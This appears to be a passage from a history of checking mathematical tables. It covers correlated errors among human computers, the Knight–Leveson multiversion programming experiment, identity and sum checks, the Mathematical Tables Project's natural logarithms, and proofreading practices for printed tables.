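Take the illustrative values p = 1/100, m = 1/10 and c = 1/1000. In a table of 100,000 entries, the comparer then faces these numbers:

| Situation | Share of entries | Entries in 100,000 | Does the comparer see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One computer wrong | 2p(1 − p) | 1,980 | Yes |
| Both wrong, with different values | p²(1 − m) | 9 | Yes |
| Both wrong, with the same value by chance | p²m | 1 | No |
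| Both wrong through a shared cause | c | 100 | No |

A single computer would leave about 1,000 separate mistakes in the table. A second computer would reduce these to one, but the 100 entries with a shared cause of error would stay wrong. The shared cause therefore leaves 100 times as many errors as chance does, although it affects only a tenth as many entries as one computer's separate mistakes.

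The comparer makes mistakes too. If he recomputes the 1,980 entries on which one computer is wrong, he gets a hundredth of them wrong, and a tenth of those mistakes match the computer's wrong value. He therefore confirms about two wrong entries, which brings the number of undetected errors from separate mistakes to three.

Using more careful computers reduces the chance agreements but not the shared errors. Halving the error rate p cuts the chance agreements from one to 0.25 and leaves all 100 shared errors. A third computer who works separately agrees with the first two on a wrong value in only p³m² of the entries, or one in 100 million. But if he uses the same misprinted book, he repeats the same 100 errors.

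The value of m depends on the kind of mistake. Replacing one random digit of a seven-figure entry can produce 63 different wrong values, so two such mistakes on one entry rarely match. Real slips are less varied. Two people who forget the same carry get the same answer, and when a value lies almost exactly between two last-place units, the only likely mistake is to round it the wrong way. For such errors m is close to 1. The same is true of the wrong-sign correction for the astronomers' noon that Sadler saw at the almanac office, since reversing the sign gives only one wrong value.

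Some entries are also harder than others, which makes errors coincide more often even when the computers have not copied from each other or shared a book. Suppose that in a table of 100,000 entries, 1,000 are so awkward that each computer gets them wrong half the time, while the error rate on the rest is about 0.5%. The average error rate is still about 1/100. But both computers are now wrong on about 250 of the awkward entries, and a tenth of those wrong pairs match, so about 25 errors go undetected instead of one.

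The comparer can estimate p, the rate of independent errors in each table, by counting disagreements, since the two tables disagree on a fraction of about 2p of the entries. Counting disagreements can't estimate c, the rate of shared errors, because the tables agree on those entries. Finding shared errors requires another kind of check, such as differencing or recomputation by a different formula.

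### How two people get the same wrong value

Copying is the most obvious way for two computers to arrive at the same error, and in one respect the easiest to prevent, since an office can separate its computers or change the pairs. Neither measure helps with an error in the formula, such as a wrong constant, because both computers will use it. Their agreement shows that they followed the instructions, but the table can still be wrong.

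Two computers can also make the same error by using the same reference book. When the almanac computer Philip Turner died in March 1800, his landlord returned books that Maskelyne had lent him, including Tobias Mayer's tables, Charles Mason's lunar tables of 1780, Lalande's tables and a book of logarithms printed at Avignon. Michael Taylor's logarithms did not come back, and Maskelyne suspected that someone had pawned or otherwise disposed of them. Taylor's is one of the tables that repeat Vlacq's misprint at 52943, so two computers who each borrowed a copy would have agreed on the wrong figure there. That error of one unit in the seventh decimal would seldom matter, but the comparer would be no more likely to catch a larger misprint in a borrowed book.

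Two people who compute a table from the same worksheet can both repeat a mistake in it. According to Times Higher Education's *Any ciphers with your supper, sir?*, Maskelyne's computers followed tables of instructions with blanks for the answers. If the instructions were to add a correction that they should have subtracted, both computers would add it. Similarly, if both of de Prony's teams received the same wrong starting value, their additions would reproduce the error, and only the mismatch at the next starting value would reveal it. Ambiguous handwriting is harder to guard against. A 1 that looks like a 7 in the source may look like a 7 to both readers, even if they work independently.

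In his 1834 article on Babbage's planned machine, Lardner recommended separate computers as the most effective check on calculation, especially if they used different methods, but warned that they often make precisely the same mistake. De Prony had more than once received the same wrong result from three or more people working separately, and William Stratford, who ran the *Nautical Almanac* from 1831, had seen similar cases.

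Lardner's best example concerns the Astronomical Society's catalogue of 2,881 stars. Two people separately calculated the position of a star in the constellation Cepheus, their results agreed in every figure, and Stratford found nothing wrong when he examined the catalogue. The astronomer Francis Baily suspected an error because of a discrepancy elsewhere, but when he recalculated the position he got the same wrong figure. He noticed that he had made the same slip as the others only when he went through the work a second time.

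With the illustrative values above, three people would agree on a wrong value by chance once in 100 million entries. Such a case should almost never occur in a catalogue of 2,881 stars, so something in the calculation for that star must have led all three to the same error. Lardner's examples are anecdotes and don't show how often such errors occurred. Nobody knows how many other stars had the same kind of error without causing a discrepancy that Baily could notice.

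Shared causes of error also make copying hard to prove. If errors coincided only by chance, two honest computers would share a wrong value about once in 100,000 entries, so a comparer who found two shared wrong values in a month's thousand entries could be confident that one computer had copied the other. If shared causes affect one entry in a thousand, the comparer should expect about one shared wrong value in every thousand entries from honest computers.

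### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

The cover text of *Mathematics at the Meridian*, a history of mathematics at Greenwich, credits Maskelyne with anticipating methods later used in safety-critical computing. The closest modern equivalent is N-version programming, which Algirdas Avižienis and Liming Chen at the University of California, Los Angeles, proposed in the late 1970s. Several programmers write separate programs from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system accepts the majority answer. The expected gain in reliability depends on the programs failing independently. Engineers could test this assumption in a way that Maskelyne could not.

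John Knight at the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson at the University of California, Irvine ran the test and published it in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Twenty-seven students in advanced computer science courses, 9 in Virginia and 18 in Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students received 15 sample inputs with the expected answers. Each program then had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. Each was given a different set, so that the same tests would not remove the same faults from all of them.

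Knight and Leveson ran each program on a million further random inputs and compared its 241 yes-or-no outputs with those of a reference program they had written and tested themselves. Any difference counted as a failure. They estimated that a million tests represented about 20 years of use if unusual events occurred every ten minutes.

The individual programs were good. Six never failed, 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the tests, and the worst failed on 9,656 of the million. But the failures bunched together. On 1,255 tests, more than one program failed:

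| Programs failing on the same test | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tests | 551 | 343 | 242 | 73 | 32 | 12 | 2 |

If program i fails with probability pᵢ and the failures are independent, the chance that no program fails on a given test is the product of the terms (1 − pᵢ). The chance that exactly one fails is the sum, over all programs, of pᵢ times the product of the other programs' (1 − pⱼ). Subtracting both from 1 gives the chance that two or more fail. With the measured failure rates, the expected number of such tests in a million is about 127, with a standard deviation of about 11. The observed 1,255 is about ten times the expected number and about 100 standard deviations above it, so Knight and Leveson rejected independence.

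A program chosen at random failed on about 702 inputs in a million, and two chosen at random both failed on about 13. Comparing their answers would therefore miss at most about 13 failures, since two failing programs can still disagree with each other. That is about 54 times fewer than with one program. If the programs had failed independently, both would have failed on only about 0.4 inputs in a million, so joint failures were about 36 times as common as independence would predict.

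Some of the shared failures occurred because several students compared the cosines of angles when the task required comparing the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the programs compared numbers to a limited number of figures. Angles of 0.0004 and 0.0008 radians both have the cosine 1.000000 to six decimals, although one is twice the other. The students had independently chosen the same shortcut, much as two human computers might both use an unsuitable formula for small angles.

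### Whether a second version is still worthwhile

Avižienis and his colleagues at UCLA disputed the experiment, arguing that students writing programs without a strict development method did not show what N-version programming could do when engineers followed its rules. Knight and Leveson answered in 1990 with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The objection gives some reason to doubt that the numbers apply to industry, and Knight and Leveson had themselves warned against generalising from one small problem. But it doesn't justify assuming independence, which anyone who relies on it has to demonstrate. Stricter rules for keeping programmers apart would not have prevented the cosine shortcut, because the students chose it without any contact.

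Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already given a mathematical reason to expect the result in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985). They let θ(x) stand for the chance that a randomly chosen programmer's program fails on input x. Two programs written separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this is

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

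The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, two programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the programmers have never communicated. The calculation above with awkward entries is an example of this formula. The same applies to any two checkers that have difficulty with the same things, including two AI models.

In *N-Version Design Versus One Good Version* (1997), Les Hatton asked whether it is better to write several versions of a program or to spend the same money on one good version. A majority vote among three of the 27 programs, chosen at random, would fail on about 37 inputs in a million, compared with 702 for a single program. This is a 19-fold improvement, far short of the roughly 640-fold improvement that independence would give. Hatton argued that it was still more than an organisation could expect to gain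 by spending the money on one better program. Against this, six of the 27 programs never failed, so one good program would have been more reliable than most of the three-program votes. But choosing a good program requires knowing in advance which ones are good, and all 27 had passed their 200 acceptance tests.

When two results disagreed, a table office could stop and work out which was right. An interceptor's launch program has to act at once, so it needs a third version to break the tie. With time to investigate, two versions are enough to expose every failure they do not share. For the average pair in the experiment, this would mean investigating about 1,380 disagreements per million inputs.

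Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software* (1989) to programs written by different methods. Each method has its own pattern of difficulty, θ_A(x) and θ_B(x), and the variance in the formula becomes the covariance between them, which can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, two programs can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

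Suppose again that each computer finds one entry in a hundred so hard that he gets it wrong half the time, but that the two use different methods and find different entries hard. Both are now wrong on about 7.6 entries in 100,000, compared with about 250 when they found the same entries hard. If the two wrong values match in a tenth of these cases, fewer than one error gets past the comparer, instead of 25. The office still pays for two computations, and each computer makes as many mistakes as before.

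## Checks by other formulas, by sums and against older tables

Computing a whole table twice by different methods takes a lot of work. An easier check is to test finished entries against a relation that the true values must satisfy. For logarithms the simplest is the product rule, log AB = log A + log B. To 16 places, ln 2 (the natural logarithm of 2, with base e, about 2.718) is 0.6931471805599453 and ln 3 is 1.0986122886681097, which add up to 1.7917594692280550. If a table's entry for ln 6 differs from this total by more than one unit in the last place, rounding cannot explain the difference, and at least one of the three entries contains a blunder.

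### Identities

The product rule can reveal errors that are too small for differencing to detect. The decimals of log 20280 must be the same as those of log 2028, because multiplying by 10 adds exactly 1 to a common logarithm. Vlacq's ten-place table of 1628 has the correct .3070679507 for 2028 but .3070679506 for 20280. Sang's *On Last-Place Errors in Vlacq's Table of Logarithms* (1874) lists six such errors at numbers ending in 0 between 20,000 and 30,000. Georg Vega had copied all six into his revised edition of 1794, although the correct figures appeared earlier in the same table and comparing them requires no arithmetic.

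The rule log ab = log a + log b cannot check entries that were computed with it. Many table makers did compute entries this way, because it saves so much work. Abraham Sharp published the logarithms of the primes up to 1,100 to 61 places, and Glaisher's *Note on the Calculation of Logarithms to a large number of places* points out that addition then gives the logarithm of every number with no larger prime factor. But if log 6 was found by adding log 2 and log 3, the sum will always agree with it, even if log 2 or log 3 is wrong. Henry Briggs's first table, the 14-place logarithms of 1 to 1000 printed in 1617, seems to contain an example. A comparison with modern values on the website of LOCOMAT, a project that reconstructs historical tables, shows errors larger than rounding at 154, 194, 239, 478 and 863. Since 478 is twice 239, Briggs probably added log 2 to a wrong value of log 239, and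 both wrong entries would then have passed the check.

The product rule holds for logarithms to any base, so if someone converted common logarithms to natural ones with a wrong value of ln 10, every entry would be wrong in the same proportion and the table would still pass every product test.

The best-known relation between sines and cosines, sin²x + cos²x = 1, is a weak test of small sines. At 1° the sine is about 0.01745, and an error e in it changes the total by only 0.035e. In a seven-place table, a blunder of 28 units in the last place of that sine shifts the total by 0.98 of a unit, and rounding the cosine can shift it by as much. The relation also holds at every angle, so it would not reveal that a computer had worked out both values for 31° instead of 30°.

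A better relation for sines is sin(60° + x) − sin(60° − x) = sin x, which uses three distant entries and needs only a subtraction. With x = 10°, the seven-place sines of 70° and 50° are 0.9396926 and 0.7660444, and they differ by 0.1736482, which is the sine of 10°. An error in any one of the three entries, including one caused by computing the sine of the wrong angle, throws the check off by the full size of the error. But a table in which every sine was too large by the same percentage would pass.

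### Two formulas for one value

When a single value is especially important, a computer can calculate it from two formulas. The logarithm of a prime number is one such value, because it is used to calculate the logarithms of all the prime's multiples. Isaac Wolfram, a Dutch artillery lieutenant, spent six years computing natural logarithms to 48 places, which were published in 1778. One of his methods was to find a multiple of the prime that differs by 1 from a number with known factors.

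Roegel (2017), in *A reconstruction of the Mathematical Tables Project’s table of natural logarithms*, illustrates this kind of check with the prime 3343. Seven times 3343 is 23,401, which is one more than 23,400 = 2³ × 3² × 5² × 13. The series ln(1 + x) = x − x²/2 + x³/3 − …, with x = 1/23,400, gives the difference between ln 23,401 and ln 23,400. Adding this difference to ln 23,400 and subtracting ln 7 gives ln 3343. A second value of ln 3343, to compare with the first, can be found from 13 × 61 × 3343 = 2,650,999, which is one less than 2³ × 5³ × 11 × 241.

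Both results come from logarithms that the computer already has. The table shows how many times each logarithm is used, with a minus sign where the computer subtracts it.

| Known logarithm | ln 2 | ln 3 | ln 5 | ln 7 | ln 11 | ln 13 | ln 61 | ln 241 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ln 3343 from 23,401 | 3 | 2 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ln 3343 from 2,650,999 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

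If ln 13 is one unit too large, one result is a unit too high and the other a unit too low, so the computer sees a difference of two units. If ln 2 is one unit too large, both results are three units too high, so they agree. The two formulas therefore do not check ln 2, although they look quite different.

Sang chose his formulas in the same way when he computed common logarithms to 28 places. For the prime 1619 he used these two equations, according to his own account of 1854, which Roegel (2021), in *Edward Sang’s steps for the construction of the logarithms of the primes*, reprints:

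1,155,999,999 = 3 × 7 × 11² × 281 × 1619

139,200,001 = 127 × 677 × 1619

The neighbouring round numbers are 2² × 17² × 10⁶ and 2⁴ × 3 × 29 × 10⁵. Log 2 enters one calculation twice and the other four times, and log 3 enters the two with opposite signs. Every other logarithm appears in only one of them, except log 10, which is exactly 1. A mistake in any single earlier logarithm would therefore have made the two results disagree. Sang chose these equations because their large numbers make the series short, and he did not mention that they also provide this check.

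### Sums and casting out nines

Adding up a block of entries is an easy way to compare two versions of a table. Someone who copies ten entries can add the copies and compare the total with that of the originals. A single wrong figure makes the totals differ, and the copyist then has only ten entries to search.

A sum check misses errors that cancel within a block. Vlacq's logarithm of 57628 is 400 units too high and his logarithm of 57629 is 400 units too low, so a block that contains both has the right total. Two entries copied in the wrong order also leave the total unchanged. Differencing easily catches both kinds of mistake.

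Some offices arranged the arithmetic so that the correct total was zero. A review of David Alan Grier's book on human computers in The Christian Science Monitor credits these "zero checks" to Mary Clem, who worked at the Iowa State Statistical Laboratory. In statistics, the deviations of a set of numbers from their average add up to zero. A total further from zero than rounding allows means that somebody made a mistake in the average or the subtractions. The check doesn't catch a miscopied original number, because the average changes with it and the deviations still add up to zero.

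Casting out nines tests a single addition or multiplication. The computer adds the digits of each number, then the digits of that sum, until one digit is left. This digit is the remainder when the number is divided by nine, with 9 counting as zero. Adding or multiplying the remainders, and reducing the answer in the same way, must give the remainder of the result. For 4813 × 11 = 52943, the digits of 4813 add up to 16, which reduces to 7, and those of 11 add up to 2. The product of 7 and 2 is 14, which reduces to 5. The digits of 52943 add up to 23, which also reduces to 5, so the result passes.

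If the computer writes 52843, the remainder is 4 and the test fails. If he writes 52934, he has the right digits in the wrong order and the test passes. Casting out nines misses every swap of digits, which was one of the most common copying mistakes. It would have missed the error in Miller's table of logarithms, where 1.27857 appears instead of 1.27875. The only single-digit errors it misses are a 0 written for a 9 and a 9 written for a 0, but a random wrong result has a one in nine chance of passing.

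Casting out elevens removes the main weakness of casting out nines by catching swaps of adjacent digits. The computer alternately adds and subtracts the digits, starting from the right, and compares remainders after division by 11. For 52943 this gives 3 − 4 + 9 − 2 + 5 = 11, a remainder of 0, as expected for a multiple of 11. For 52934 it gives 13, a remainder of 2, so the test catches the swap. Neither test detects wrong starting numbers, and neither works on rounded results.

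### The Mathematical Tables Project's natural logarithms

Most of the workers at the Mathematical Tables Project could only add, so its planners needed checks that consisted mainly of addition. The Project used nearly every method described so far on its table of natural logarithms, published in four volumes in 1941. The first two volumes give the logarithms of the whole numbers from 1 to 99,999 to 16 places. The other two give the logarithms of numbers up to 10 in steps of 0.0001.

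The Project started from Wolfram's logarithms in Vega's reprint of 1794. Wolfram's table covers every whole number up to 2200, and the primes and some composite numbers (products of smaller numbers) up to 10,009. The Project found the logarithms of other composite numbers by adding those of their factors. For a prime n above 10,009 it used the formula

ln n = ½[ln(n − 1) + ln(n + 1)] + 1/(2n² − 1) + 1/(3(2n² − 1)³) + …

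The formula works because n − 1 and n + 1 are both even, and so have smaller factors with known logarithms, and because their product, n² − 1, is very close to n². The series supplies the small remaining difference. Roegel (2016) notes in *A reconstruction of Peters's table of 7-place logarithms* that de Prony's bureau had used the same formula for part of its tables about 150 years earlier.

The prime 10,037 lies between 10,036 = 2² × 13 × 193 and 10,038 = 2 × 3 × 7 × 239. To find its natural logarithm, a computer adds the logarithms of these factors, halves the total, and adds 1/201,482,737, or about 0.00000000496320436. The next term of the series is about four millionths of a unit in the 20th place, so the Project left it out.

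This plan suited the staff. Each of the 8,361 primes between 10,009 and 100,000 requires one division, and the other nine-tenths of the numbers in that range need only addition. NIST reports that the Project had only a few adding machines, all second-hand, which its leaders used for starting values and for verifying results. According to *The Mathematical Tables Project*, a short history by the US National Security Agency, one group of workers did each calculation and passed it to another group to check for errors.

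The computers worked to 20 places and differenced the results. They then rounded to 16 places and differenced again, which could reveal slips in rounding or copying. Roegel expects occasional errors of one unit to have remained in the 20th place. Such an error changes the 16th place only if the last four figures lie at the boundary between rounding up and down, which happens about once in 10,000 entries. Even if every working value had been wrong by one unit, only about ten of the 100,000 printed logarithms would have been rounded wrongly, each with an error of barely more than half a unit in the 16th place.

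The planners derived the last two volumes from the first two. Since 0.0002 is 2 divided by 10,000, its logarithm is ln 2 − 4 ln 10. The computers therefore subtracted 4 ln 10, about 9.2103403719761827, from every 20-place value on the worksheets. To check the subtractions, they added the 20-place values in groups of ten. The total for ten whole numbers had to exceed that for the corresponding ten decimals by exactly 40 ln 10, or about 92.103403719761827. Any other difference meant a mistake in one of the two groups.

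The comparison could not reveal an error made before the subtraction. If a computer had added the logarithms of 101 and 103 wrongly when working out ln 10,403, both ln 10,403 and ln 1.0403 would have been wrong by the same amount, and the two totals would still have differed by 40 ln 10.

An outside table could reveal such errors. In England, Alexander Thompson was publishing a new table of common logarithms, *Logarithmetica Britannica*, in parts, and those for 10,000 to 20,000 and 30,000 to 100,000 were available. Thompson had worked separately, so slips by the Project's computers could not have entered his table. The Project added his logarithms in groups of ten, multiplied each total by ln 10 to convert it to natural logarithms, and compared the result with the corresponding total from its own table. This took 8,000 multiplications, a tenth of the number needed to compare the entries one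 by one. The Project found no errors in either table.

The totals cannot agree exactly, because of rounding. Thompson's table has 20 places, so the total of ten correctly rounded entries can be wrong by up to 5 units in the 20th place. Multiplying by ln 10 increases this to 11.5 units, and the Project's ten entries can add another 5. A gap of 17 units or more therefore means that one of the tables contains a blunder. Seventeen units is less than two-thousandths of a unit in the 16th place, so the comparison was far more precise than the printed table required. Two opposite errors in the same group could still have cancelled out, but differencing would probably have found them.

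Thompson's part for 20,000 to 30,000 was not yet in print, but the comparison still provided some protection there. A wrong logarithm for a prime such as 20,011 would also have made the entry for 40,022 wrong, and the Project did compare that entry. The same holds for primes below 10,000, which have multiples in the range Thompson covered. A copying mistake in an entry from the missing part would not have spread to other entries, so only differencing and the totals of ten could have caught it.

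Herbert Salzer, who worked on the third and fourth volumes, gave Gertrude Blanch most of the credit for the quality of the Project's tables. The errata columns of *Mathematical Tables and other Aids to Computation* (1943), the National Research Council's quarterly journal, listed corrections to several of the Project's volumes within a few years. The NSA's history is therefore too generous in claiming that readers found few errors in the tables, if any.

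### The errors in Wolfram's table

The Project compared its results with the first 20 decimals of Wolfram's logarithms and found that 13 of Wolfram's entries were wrong. Roegel thinks most, and perhaps all, were misprints. Earlier readers had already reported 11 of the 13, according to Archibald (1950), in *New information concerning Isaac Wolfram’s life and calculations*.

| Number | Factors | First report |
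|---|---|---|
| 829 | prime | Simkiss, 1874 (unpublished); Duarte, 1927 |
| 1099 | 7 × 157 | Kulik, 1824 |
| 1409 | prime | Gray, 1865 |
| 1937 | 13 × 149 | before 1941 |
| 1938 | 2 × 3 × 17 × 19 | before 1941 |
| 2093 | 7 × 13 × 23 | the Project, 1941 |
| 3571 | prime | Peters and Stein, 1922 |
| 4757 | 67 × 71 | before 1941 |
| 6343 | prime | Steinhauser, 1880 |
| 7853 | prime | Burckhardt, 1817 |
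| 8023 | 71 × 113 | the Project, 1941 |
| 8837 | prime | Duarte, 1933 |
| 9623 | prime | Duarte, 1933 |

Six of the 13 numbers are composite, including the two that nobody had reported before. Anyone with Vega's reprint could have tested ln 2093 by adding the printed logarithms of 7, 13 and 23, but the error went unreported for 147 years after the reprint appeared. Most users probably needed only a few entries at a time and had no reason to test the others. Three writers reported the error at 1099 between 1824 and 1867, so even the known errors did not reach every user.

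Wolfram himself recorded four errors, at 1900, 4357, 7247 and 8963, in a letter of 1781. Those at 7247 and 8963 were still in Vega's reprint 13 years later, and the Venezuelan mathematician F. J. Duarte listed them in 1933. The Project used that reprint, but its list omits both errors. The wrong figures probably lie beyond the 20th decimal, where the Project stopped comparing.

At least one published correction to Wolfram's table was itself wrong. In 1824 the mathematician Jakob Kulik published a list of 17 errors common to Wolfram's and Vega's tables, and Archibald notes that one of them, at 1658, was not an error. Wolfram's entry for 829 was wrong, and 1658 is twice 829, so Kulik probably added ln 2 to the entry for 829, found that the sum disagreed with the entry for 1658, and blamed the wrong entry. The product rule shows that a set of entries is inconsistent, but a further relation is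 needed to identify the wrong one. The formula the Project used for primes would have settled the question, because it gives ln 829 from the logarithms of 828 and 830.

If the Project had relied on the wrong value of ln 829, more than a hundred entries in its table would have been wrong. Differencing would have made them easy to find, because multiples of 829 lie 829 lines apart and each error would have shown up on its own. The errors would also have been the same size, which would have pointed to ln 829 as the source. The Project could therefore start from an old table that contained errors, provided that it tested the values it computed from that table.

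### Sang's decision to start again

Sang wanted to make a nine-place table of the logarithms of all numbers up to a million, and his first idea was to interpolate between the entries of published tables. He rejected it because he would have depended on calculations that nobody had checked. All the published tables went back to Briggs and Vlacq, and Vlacq had computed 70,000 of his logarithms with only two figures more than he printed, by a method with no built-in check. Even if all of Vlacq's ten-place entries had been right, interpolating between them would often have left the seventh place uncertain.

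Callet's table of 1795 gave the logarithms of the primes below 1,100 to about 60 places, far more than Sang needed. But Sang found no sufficient account of how anyone had computed them, and an undetected error could have spread through everything he built on them. He therefore computed these logarithms himself, each only once, and used Callet's values as a check. His results agreed with Callet's to 27 places, and in the 28th, where small differences were to be expected, he adopted Callet's figures. Above 1,100 he had nothing to compare with, so he computed each prime's logarithm by two methods and traced every disagreement to its source.

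Sang also kept a record of every step, so that anyone could trace a suspected error. The Project's worksheets could serve the same purpose while they survived, but Wolfram's readers had only the printed results.

For more than two centuries, comparing two printed tables of common logarithms usually meant comparing two copies of Vlacq's. In the 1870s Sang compared his own logarithms of the numbers from 20,000 to 30,000 with Vlacq's and found 42 errors in Vlacq's. Forty were errors in the last place, which differencing would mostly have missed, and two were misprints. Vega had corrected one misprint but copied the other and all 40 last-place errors. Sang expected nearly 300 errors in the 70,000 logarithms Vlacq had computed. According to *A reconstruction of Bauschinger and Peters's eight-place table of logarithms* (Roegel, 2016), hardly anyone besides de Prony and Sang had computed logarithms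 afresh by 1900, and most of their results remained unpublished.

In 1940, the German table maker Johann Peters prepared a seven-place table of antilogarithms, which give the number corresponding to each logarithm. He computed the values from a 15-place table of 1886, but his interpolation could leave errors of up to 0.502 of a unit in the last place, just enough to round a few entries the wrong way. He reduced the largest error to 0.5 by comparing his results with Robert Shortrede's table from the 1840s. Because he had not copied from Shortrede, he could use disagreements between the two tables to find entries that needed closer examination.

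Sang's method took far more labour. He worked on his tables for 40 years with the help of his daughters Flora and Jane, filled about 50 manuscript volumes, and reached 370,000 of the million numbers he had planned. The Project had a much larger staff and an old table to start from, and it checked its results against a new table that Sang did not have. Neither Wolfram's table nor Callet's included proof of its accuracy. Callet's was right to 27 places in every value Sang tested, but Wolfram's had 13 errors in the first 20.

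## Copying, typesetting and proofreading

Most of the 13 errors in Wolfram's logarithms were probably misprints rather than arithmetical mistakes. Checking a computer's working sheets cannot prevent misprints, because copyists, compositors and pressmen handle the figures afterwards. Campbell-Kelly (1987) reports in *Charles Babbage's Table of Logarithms (1827)* that Babbage was convinced typesetting and printing caused far more errors in tables than computation did. Much of the complexity of his planned Difference Engine came from his attempt to make it set its own results for printing.

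### How a correct manuscript became a wrong page

The American astronomer Wallace Eckert was one of the few people who counted the errors in a table's first proofs. In 1940 he became director of the US Naval Observatory's Nautical Almanac Office, which produced an Air Almanac for wartime navigators. For the 1941 edition, the office calculated the figures on an IBM 405 accounting machine, and a printer set them by hand in movable type. The first page proofs contained 840 errors, according to Columbia University Computing History's *World War II American Air and Nautical Almanacs*. A year's almanac had 730 pages of about 3,000 figures each, so roughly one figure in 2,600 was wrong.

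The printer then corrected the type, but the new proofs still contained 68 errors because he had made some of the corrections wrongly. That is about one faulty correction in twelve. At that rate, if the readers had found every error, the next proofs would have contained five or six errors, and the ones after that probably none. A proof therefore needs another reading after each round of corrections. Eckert's staff kept checking until they had removed all the errors, a process he called costly and demoralising.

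Type could also move after the final proofreading. If one figure fell out, the pressman could see the gap and fill it, but if two fell out and he swapped them when putting them back, the page looked correct and nobody had a reason to check it again. Campbell-Kelly cites an example Lardner gave in 1834, in which loose type in Vlacq's tables caused an error that several later tables repeated. Worn type also caused errors, since a damaged 8 can print like a 3.

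Table makers tried to reduce copying. The compositors of Babbage's 1827 logarithms worked directly from Callet's printed table of 1795, without a manuscript. Comrie and Johann Peters planned two tables of trigonometric functions for every second of arc, each with 648,000 entries on 900 pages. Comrie's staff built up the values on a Burroughs adding machine and pasted up its printed output, as they did for the almanac. A worker could still paste a strip in the wrong place, but that would spoil a whole run of entries, which is easier to notice than one wrong digit.

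### Reading proofs against other tables

Proofreaders often worked in pairs. One read the figures aloud from the copy while the other followed the proof and marked any differences. Neither had to look back and forth between two pages, which is how someone checking alone loses their place. The reader had to call out single digits because "fifteen" and "fifty" sound alike. A tired listener could still look at a 3, hear "eight", and let it pass.

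Proofreading against the copy can find only the mistakes made after the copy was prepared. Charles Hutton, who taught mathematics at the Royal Military Academy in Woolwich, therefore began by checking the copy itself. He wanted to replace Sherwin's tables, whose later editions had become too inaccurate to use. In a preface to *Mathematical Tables* dated 1785, he explained that he had compared the best edition of Sherwin with the tables of Briggs, Vlacq, Gardiner and others, and had found new errors in all of them. In Sherwin he also found several thousand last figures that were not rounded to the nearest unit. Gardiner had edited that edition of Sherwin, and in the year it appeared he also published his own table, in which those figures were right.

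Several people read every proof sheet of Hutton's book several times and compared it with the best earlier tables. The book was in the press for seven or eight years. The fifth edition of 1811 still listed four errors in its tables, one of them in the logarithm of the tangent of 45°. A reader who knew some trigonometry could have corrected that error without another table, because the tangent of 45° is 1 and its logarithm is 0, which such tables printed as 10.0000000 to avoid negative numbers.

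Babbage described his own proofreading in more detail. The army officer Thomas Colby needed about 250 sets of seven-place logarithms for the survey of Ireland and persuaded Babbage to produce them. Before the type was set, Babbage's readers compared Callet's table with Vega's ten-place one and marked in red every last figure that Callet had rounded up. The printer put a dot under these figures. The preface, which Trinity College Dublin's *Table of the logarithms of the natural numbers from 1 to 108000* reproduces in part from the 1844 impression, then lists nine readings of the proofs:

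| Reading | Compared with | Numbers covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Callet, the marked copy | 1 to 108,000 |
| 2 | Hutton, fourth edition, 1804 | 1 to 100,000 |
| 3 | Vega, 1794 | 1 to 100,000 |
| 4 | Vega, then Callet for the last 8,000 | 1 to 108,000 |
| 5 | Briggs, 1633 | 1 to 20,000 |
| 6 | Vega | 1 to 47,500 |
| 7 | Gardiner, 1742 | all that Gardiner's table contains |
| 8 | Taylor, 1792 | all that Taylor's table contains |
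| 9 | Taylor, with different readers | all that Taylor's table contains |

The printer made corrections after the third reading and supplied new proofs for the fourth and fifth. He then cast the stereotype plates, and the last four readings used proofs from the plates.

Only the first 20,000 logarithms were read all nine times. Those from 20,001 to 47,500 were read eight times, those from 47,501 to 100,000 seven times, and those beyond 100,000 far fewer. Hutton's fourth edition stopped at 100,000, although the fifth, in print since 1811, went to 108,000. Campbell-Kelly thinks Callet was probably the first to go that far. If he is right, the older tables of Gardiner and Taylor did not cover all of the last 8,000 numbers, and for at least part of that range the readers compared the new pages only with Callet's, from which the compositors had set them. They could find the printer's mistakes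 this way, but not Callet's.

The errors found match this difference in coverage. In 1926 James Henderson reported many errors in Babbage's table beyond 100,000. *An Index of Mathematical Tables* (1962) reports that a later comparison of that part with Bauschinger and Peters's 1910 table found two serious errors and 450 errors of one unit in the last figure, about one entry in 18. The *Index* still describes Babbage's table as one of the most accurate ever printed.

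Campbell-Kelly blames hurried proofreading, and the work was certainly hurried. In the summer of 1826 the printer went bankrupt while Babbage was planning a trip to Paris to check doubtful logarithms against de Prony's manuscript. Colby supervised the readings until he had to leave for Ireland, where he tried to finish them in a tent on a mountain about 2,800 feet high. In October he admitted that he had skimped on the later part. The survey needed the book, so the printer produced the first edition before the readers had finished checking the plates. It included a list of eight errata.

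The 450 small errors almost certainly came from the copy rather than from haste, because they were errors of a single unit, and a compositor who picks up the wrong piece of type is as likely to be out by five as by one. Callet had rounded his last figures carelessly. Below 100,000, readers could find the mistakes by looking at the extra figures in Vega's table, but beyond 100,000 they had nothing to check against. More time would not have helped there unless Babbage had found or computed another table for that range.

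Below 100,000 the readers had more tables, but these could share a misprint of Vlacq's, as they did at 52943.

### Stereotype plates

Babbage chose Callet's table as his copy partly because it was the first printed from stereotype plates. He distrusted movable type, and in *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* he argued that a table on plates could become perfect over time, because the owner could correct each error without disturbing the rest of the page.

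A plate protects the figures only once it is cast, and it preserves any change in the type since the last proof. Babbage had the loose type read five times before casting, because correcting plates was expensive, and then had proofs from the plates read four more times. Comrie, who worked a century later, knew the printing trade from his youth in New Zealand. According to Sadler, he refused to accept that printers' errors existed if the author had insisted on plates, because any wrong figure in the book would have been in the proofs the author passed.

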